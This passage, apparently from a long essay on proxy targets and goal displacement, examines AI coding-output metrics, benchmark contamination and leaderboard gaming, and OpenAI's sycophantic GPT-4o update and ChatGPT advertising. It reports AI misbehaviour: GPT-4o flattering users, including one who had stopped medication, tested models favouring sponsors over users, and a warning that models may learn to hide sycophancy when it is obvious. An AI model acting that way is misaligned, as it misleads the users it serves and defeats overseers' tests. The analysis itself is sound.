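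The multitask model predicts that people will neglect unmeasured tasks such as code review. But the volume of AI-written code might have overwhelmed reviewers even without a target, and the study has no comparison company that adopted the tools without one. It is also unclear whether the neglect did much damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure does not capture security faults, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. The company stated a goal but managed by a substitute measure, and He and colleagues could not establish whether the two had diverged because they could not measure how much the additional code was worth.

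### From code written to software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring what the code was for. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when more than 100,000 developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool they studied: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

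| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain is smaller for measures closer to what users receive. A manager counting commits would report a 180% rise, while one counting releases would report 30%. Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so this is not a randomised experiment. But adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, and the same method found no such effects for coding tools without AI. Anyone attributing the gains to self-selection would also have to explain why they shrink so steadily from one stage to the next.

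Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the changes and prepare the release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that person's time. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace another (zero would mean not at all). In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

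Y = [½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort at the next stage. Both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26.

Developers who write far more code than they release may be working towards the right goal and waiting for a reviewer, which is a bottleneck rather than goal displacement. The study shows how badly a count of commits would mislead a firm that adopted it as a target, but it does not show that firms did so.

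The researchers also measured the release and use of new apps in four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though very little in one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the researchers cannot tell which from the data. The study leaves out software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where the benefits may be larger.

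### Targets for using AI

Some companies now expect AI use itself from their employees. He et al. cite Shopify, an e-commerce company that called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Using AI is a means to better or cheaper software, so a firm that rewards AI use rewards an input rather than the result.

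At the company that doubled its output, the heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output after adopting it, while light users gained nothing. This may not support such a policy, since the heaviest users may have used AI so much because they already had a lot of work to ship. Spending on the main AI tool also rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer a month, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

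Those developers had a target for pull requests, not for AI use, and the tools were free to them. If their pay had depended on AI use, they could have raised their use by running agents on tasks nobody needed. The link between use and output might then have broken down, as the link between money and interest rates did when the Bank of England began to rely on it.

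## Benchmarks and leaderboards as targets

Good benchmark scores can attract customers and investors, so a laboratory has reasons to raise a model's score even if the ability being tested stays the same. It can do so by training on the test questions, publishing only the best of many attempts, or tuning the model to the tastes of the people who judge it.

### How well benchmarks measure abilities to begin with

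Some benchmarks may be poor measures before anyone optimises for them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined what evidence designers offer that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts assess the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

Most of the papers (78%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. To compare results, 16% used error estimates or statistical tests. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

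The choice of questions can also narrow what a score means. If a benchmark reuses an exam that bans calculators, its questions will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and the score won't predict how a model handles harder numbers. Sometimes the benchmark is sound but people read too much into it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of maths problems, a generally valid test of school maths, but they are less satisfied with its use as a test of logical reasoning.

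A test may be valid even if the paper describing it gives no evidence of validity. The reviewers' judgements also varied, with agreement averaging 0.52 (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement) on the 46 papers that two of them assessed. The review also left out tests that companies release without a conference paper. It still shows that many benchmarks enter use before anyone has checked them properly, much as American hospitals adopted predicted cost as a measure of illness.

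### Leaked answers

Some of the public text that language models train on contains benchmark questions and their answers, a problem that researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has the skill to solve a share *a* of the questions and has also memorised the answers to a random share *c*. Its expected score is

score = a + c(1 − a)

A model that has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's questions and can solve 60% of the rest scores 68%. A better model that has also memorised 20% but can solve 70% of the rest scores 76%, so both scores are too high but the ranking is correct. If the weaker model has instead memorised 30% and the better one none, they score 72% and 70%, and the weaker model ranks higher.

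Benchmark questions can end up in training data without any cheating, because developers cannot easily find every copy. Models do significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the originals had leaked. They add that a popular benchmark can lose value even without a leak, because researchers keep the techniques that raise the score and their methods gradually come to suit that particular test. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics are attractive as tests partly because they have no known answers to leak.

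SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had both leaks and faulty tasks. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the old code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

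OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini gave the correct fix, down to the line numbers, from the task's identification code alone. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so readers cannot adjust the scores for memorisation.

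Engineers also audited 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

Contamination does more damage when the tests are flawed, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet requirements that nobody could guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had added the option the tests required. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without contamination, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

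Epoch AI estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, at 5% to 10%. OpenAI checked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where flaws were most likely, but the number it found exceeds Epoch AI's estimate even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. When Epoch AI upgraded that software for its own *SWE-bench Verified* results in February 2026 and changed the limits on how much text models could use, the models' performance improved significantly.

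### What the tests leave out

Passing the tests is only a proxy for writing a fix that a project would accept. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks something else. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by five AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without telling them which were which.

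The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time, so some rejections are noise. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On this scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the score from the automated tests. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would have failed review, because they had poor style, broke other code, or did not solve the reported problem.

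METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on 47 fixes and could be off by about 13 points in either direction. The gap would shrink to roughly 16 points if the true rate were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. In a small check, only one of 27 tasks had a fix that the tests wrongly failed. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. Most fixes that fail the tests are probably wrong, but the tests are more likely to be at fault when a strong model repeatedly fails the same task.

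The models may have been able to write acceptable code despite the gap, because each had one attempt, without the chance a human programmer would have to revise it after a review. The gap also does not prove that optimisation was the cause, because the tests never measured readability. If laboratories had been raising test scores at the expense of quality, the gap should have widened over time. Test scores did rise faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, well within the margin of error.

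OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark suggests that it still had the score's purpose in mind. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop it, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, according to METR. But the evidence OpenAI published also implicated its own model.

### The best of many private attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so it has no fixed set of questions to leak. Software converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

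Every score rests on a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. Suppose a laboratory privately tests several variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,300. Their measured scores vary around that value by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The laboratory then publishes the variant that scored highest.

| Variants tested | Expected score of the winner | Score it deserves |
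|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,306 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 1,315 | 1,300 |
| 27 | 1,320 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 1,322 | 1,300 |

If the laboratory tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the top scorer, it gains 20 points without improving its model. Half of this advantage disappears if the published version then receives as many new votes as it had in testing and the site counts all of them equally. If the variants also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner scores about 1,328, and half of its 28-point gain is real, though only in the sense that Arena voters prefer the model.

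*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some laboratories could test several private variants of a model and choose which to release, because the leaderboard site did not require them to publish the scores of the variants they rejected. The researchers combined several sources covering 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

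To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is statistical noise. This is correct, but a laboratory that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise. LMArena's stronger objection is that the benefit is small. It calculates that testing 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points, which disappear as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win 51.6% of contests.

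Singh and colleagues' estimates are much larger but inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. As LMArena points out, such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena's estimate covers only the gain from luck and leaves out the gain from finding the variant that voters like best. LMArena regards that second gain as legitimate, because a good benchmark should help laboratories find their best models.

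LMArena also denied favouritism and said that any laboratory may test private variants. By its count, it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, test nine. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with the laboratories at the top of the ranking.

The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply avoided the central point, which is that a laboratory can see all its variants' scores before choosing which one to release, even if the site publishes only the released model's score. LMArena later promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes if the laboratory had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but a laboratory can still use private tests to learn what voters like. To limit that, Singh and colleagues propose a cap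 of perhaps three variants at a time and permanent publication of every score.

### Tuning to the voters' tastes

Laboratories can also learn voters' tastes from the prompts and votes that their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Fully open-source models received another 8.8%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%. This is close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9%, although LMArena accused the researchers of putting the total at 8.8%.

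Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them; 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of their contests against a Llama model. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that a language model, not people, had judged the contests. The experiment therefore indicates how much laboratories could gain by training on Arena data, but not how much any of them gained on the live site.

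Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-documented case of tuning a model to please leaderboard voters. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the Arena, putting it in second place. Developers then noticed that Meta had released a different version to the public. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's documents described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality".

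LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the site adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, this version fell from second to fifth. The version Meta had released came 32nd.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised, although the company had not explicitly broken the rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and denied a rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me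 what to do*. His account is compatible with Meta's denial, because using different models for different benchmarks does not require training them on test questions.

The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference between the versions, because many models on the Arena have nearly equal scores. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at the time. But it had weaknesses that Arena voters could not discover, because the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words. On a test of reading comprehension, Maverick correctly answered 28% of questions about stories of roughly 90,000 words, compared with 91% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

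Meta advertised Llama 4 using the Arena score of a tuned version but released a different version to the public, so the score seems to have shaped its publicity more than its product. Goal displacement would have gone further if Meta had released the tuned version to everyone because it scored well.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) argues that AI is more vulnerable to this problem than schools or businesses are, because a model can adapt to an evaluation without human involvement, whereas a teacher has to work out how to prepare pupils for a test. This is true when developers use a benchmark's scoring rule as a training reward, but a model's parameters do not change during an ordinary benchmark test. For Llama 4, people built the variant, submitted it and decided how to advertise the result.

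### Why rankings may survive

Benchmarks have driven a great deal of progress despite their flaws, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has tried to explain why. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that model rankings often hold up even when absolute scores do not, so a benchmark that measures a model's quality poorly can still be a good guide to which of two models is better.

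The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat other programs at classifying them, which set off the deep-learning boom. Researchers then competed on the same images for years. If they had merely been fitting their models to those images, the later gains should have shrunk or vanished on new images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar tested whether years of reusing the same test images had inflated ImageNet scores. They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and an improvement on the old images usually meant a slightly larger one on the new. Recht and colleagues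 concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that reuse had not caused the drop.

Rankings are most reliable when all the models have had similar preparation, as with the two equally contaminated models that scored 68% and 76%. Entrants to the ImageNet competition largely trained on the same photographs, but language-model developers choose their own training data, so one model may have had far more training on a benchmark's task than another. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner proposed correcting for this by giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Outsiders can do this only with models they can train, which excludes many of the leading commercial ones.

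METR's results partly support Hardt. Maintainers accepted more fixes from the newest Claude model than from the oldest, in line with the models' test scores. Smaller differences in test scores were less reliable. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of fixes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but maintainers accepted about the same number. GPT-5 had 61 passing fixes, but its code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models. Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd is harder to reconcile with Hardt's defence, because Meta had prepared one version specially for the voters.

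A ranking is also not enough for some purposes. A hospital that wants to use a model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, because even the best one available may make too many.

### Gains on paid work

Newer tests suggest that AI ability has grown quickly even while laboratories were gaming older ones. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

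Contamination and luck are unlikely to explain a rise this large. A model able to complete 2.5% of the projects would, by the formula for leaked answers, have to memorise acceptable work for about 40% of them to reach 41.3%. Picking the luckiest of many variants would add a few points at most. Tuning to the judges is harder to rule out, because polished presentation may make a project look better than it is. Anthropic now features the index in a product launch, so laboratories have the same reasons to optimise for it as they had for SWE-bench Verified and the Arena.

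## User approval and engagement at ChatGPT

OpenAI collects votes from ChatGPT's users much as Chatbot Arena collects them from its visitors. In a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how OpenAI's chief executive came to put the chatbot's popularity ahead of more speculative projects. Users' votes had already helped to make ChatGPT popular. Schechner and colleagues report that it showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o, the default model from May 2024. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on the Arena. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

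OpenAI had also written in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a more precise rule from the same document, that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anyone can check whether a model follows this rule by asking it a question twice, once with an opinion attached.

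### The April 2025 update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest account of what went wrong. The company trains each update with several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer. The weight on each reward affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the effect of its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

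Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs reward has a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.25. Suppose two changes each raise *w* by 0.15, starting from zero. Either change alone would leave the honest answer 0.4 points ahead, but both together would put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead.

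OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the real weights, or the result of training the same model without the thumbs reward. One of its model designers also blamed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the teams who examined the update also found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's explanation fits the experiments on sycophancy, but outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

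### How the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, and hands-on checks by experts, which staff called "vibe checks". It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage.

The automated tests generally looked good. One of a handful of candidates, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off.

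Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests. Either way, it had to choose between good numbers and experts' impressions. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

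None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so the difficulty of measuring it is a poor excuse. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Serious harm to a few people would also have been hard to detect in an A/B test. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. At that rate, a test on 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If all of them went from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

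### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's brief lists more alarming reports, including one in which the chatbot praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

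By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but it may still reward flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered may stay satisfied for a long time.

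The restored version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI withdrew the most extreme version within days, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August, so users had a milder form of the problem for months.

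### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

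Outsiders can check OpenAI's announcements, but most of the other changes happen inside the company. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

The evidence about the models themselves is better. OpenAI designed GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, to be less agreeable. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests mostly concern people in distress, so they are weaker evidence about everyday flattery, such as praise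 for a bad business plan.

Results like these may not last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, using both the chat website and the API, which connects other companies' software to the models. Two graders scored the models' behaviour. When the researchers tested the same API service two months apart, the model's behaviour had completely reversed. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next unless OpenAI discloses what it has changed.

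Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warned in an interview that a company trying to train a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious" (Goldman, 2025). Such a model could pass a test for gushing praise and still bias its advice towards what the user wants to hear.

### Daily users as a target

OpenAI's interest in how often people return predates the April update. In early 2023, it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important metric.

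In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

A count of daily users does not measure time spent, because someone who asks one quick question and someone who chats for five hours each count as one user. OpenAI can therefore try to increase its daily users while keeping its word about time spent.

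OpenAI has a reasonable argument for tracking return visits, since people tend to abandon tools that do not help them, but frequent use is not enough to show that a person is doing well. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

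Growth became more urgent after GPT-5 came out. Many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

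A company can pursue a growth target without making its chatbot more flattering. According to Schechner and colleagues, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products also wanted to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, and to help users discover features it already had. Any of these changes could bring people back for good reasons.

Altman's top priority in his "code red" memo of December 2025 was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and he gave reaching the top of the Arena as an example. Training on such signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users, according to one person who had worked on GPT-4o. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

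The memo is good evidence that OpenAI was still optimising for user approval after the April failure. Only OpenAI can check how much weight user approval now has and whether the safeguards hold. Several families have sued the company, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety, but the reporting on its metrics relies on employees and internal memos rather than on documents from those lawsuits.

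### Advertising

Before 2026, a free user who never subscribed mostly cost OpenAI money. Advertising gives the company a more direct reason to want that user to return, because each visit is another chance to show an ad.

Altman called ads a "last resort" in 2024, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026). OpenAI announced them in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would be separate, clearly labelled and have no influence on answers, and that it would put users' trust ahead of revenue. It also repeated that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Tests began in the United States on 9 February for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

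By 31 August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so this was less than a dollar a year per user. OpenAI has plenty of room to seek more ad revenue, and it plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants, runs an auction among advertisers and places the ad. Using a dedicated system for this makes it easier to keep advertisers' money from influencing the answers, but does not guarantee it.

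The rules on which ads may appear have been less stable. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August. In January, OpenAI had said that ads would not appear near conversations about health during the test. It can accept health advertisers without breaking that promise if their ads appear elsewhere, but the company is willing to revise its limits as the business grows.

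*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, by outside researchers Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), discusses who sees the ads. Their audit, described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, used 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts representing poorer users were more likely to see ads, and the odds fell by about 18% for every extra $10,000 of household income. The audit could not establish why, and it did not test whether advertisers' money affected the answers.

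SE Ranking, a marketing firm, came a little closer by collecting answers and ads for 50,006 commercial prompts. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the advertiser was also a source cited in ChatGPT's answer in only 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. This is mildly reassuring, but a relevant company might deserve a citation whether or not it pays, and an answer can favour a product without citing its maker. A stronger test would compare ChatGPT's answers to the same questions before and after a company starts buying ads.

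OpenAI reports that its measures of consumer trust did not fall during the early trial, but users can hardly lose trust over a bias they cannot see. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* similarly argues that outside checks cannot rule out subtle favouritism without access to the training data and methods.

The separation matters because models do not reliably protect users' interests when they conflict with a sponsor's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in such conflicts and found that most favoured the company over the user in many situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much, and in 94%, GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options. These laboratory tests did not examine ChatGPT's live ads, but they show what could happen if OpenAI let advertising into the answers.

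### How far the case counts as displacement

The April launch meets all three conditions for goal displacement. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, chose HH because users liked it, and found within days that HH broke the rule.

It is less clear whether approval displaced usefulness for longer. The quick rollback is some evidence that it did not, but the complaints threatened OpenAI's reputation, so a company interested only in growth might have done the same. OpenAI later made GPT-5 less agreeable at the risk of losing users, which is stronger evidence. The company also decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests, but Fortune (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, or perhaps 100,000 people.

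The evidence on motives is weaker. OpenAI said it considers "usage patterns", among other things, in A/B tests, but did not explain how much they counted in the decision to launch HH. Some of the employees who described the importance of return rates were anonymous, and some may have been on the losing side of the argument. OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely taken approval as proof of usefulness, which would be surrogation, or they may have seen the difference and wanted the growth. The October memo suggests that competition was a motive, but it came six months later and does not establish why they launched HH.

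OpenAI has promised to block launches over bad behaviour, and its launch decisions can help show whether its priorities have changed. The most convincing evidence would be OpenAI withholding an update because it was too flattering, even though users liked it and returned to it more often.

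## Company missions and the need for money

Every subscriber or advertiser that ChatGPT gains helps OpenAI pay for the chips it needs for research. OpenAI's founders had hoped not to depend on such income. Because OpenAI and its rivals need it, they run the risk that Michels saw in the German socialists' need for organisation, which is that a means becomes an end in itself.

### OpenAI's changing form

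OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit corporation. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, OpenAI's founders declared in the certificate of incorporation that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes a 2016 application for tax exemption in which they said the goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity".

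In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI still described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The removal of "safely" attracted the most criticism, but it may mean little, because the shorter wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which discusses safety at length. The removal of the financial clause is more revealing, because OpenAI had taken on profit-seeking investors in 2019 and continued for several years to describe itself as not needing to generate a return.

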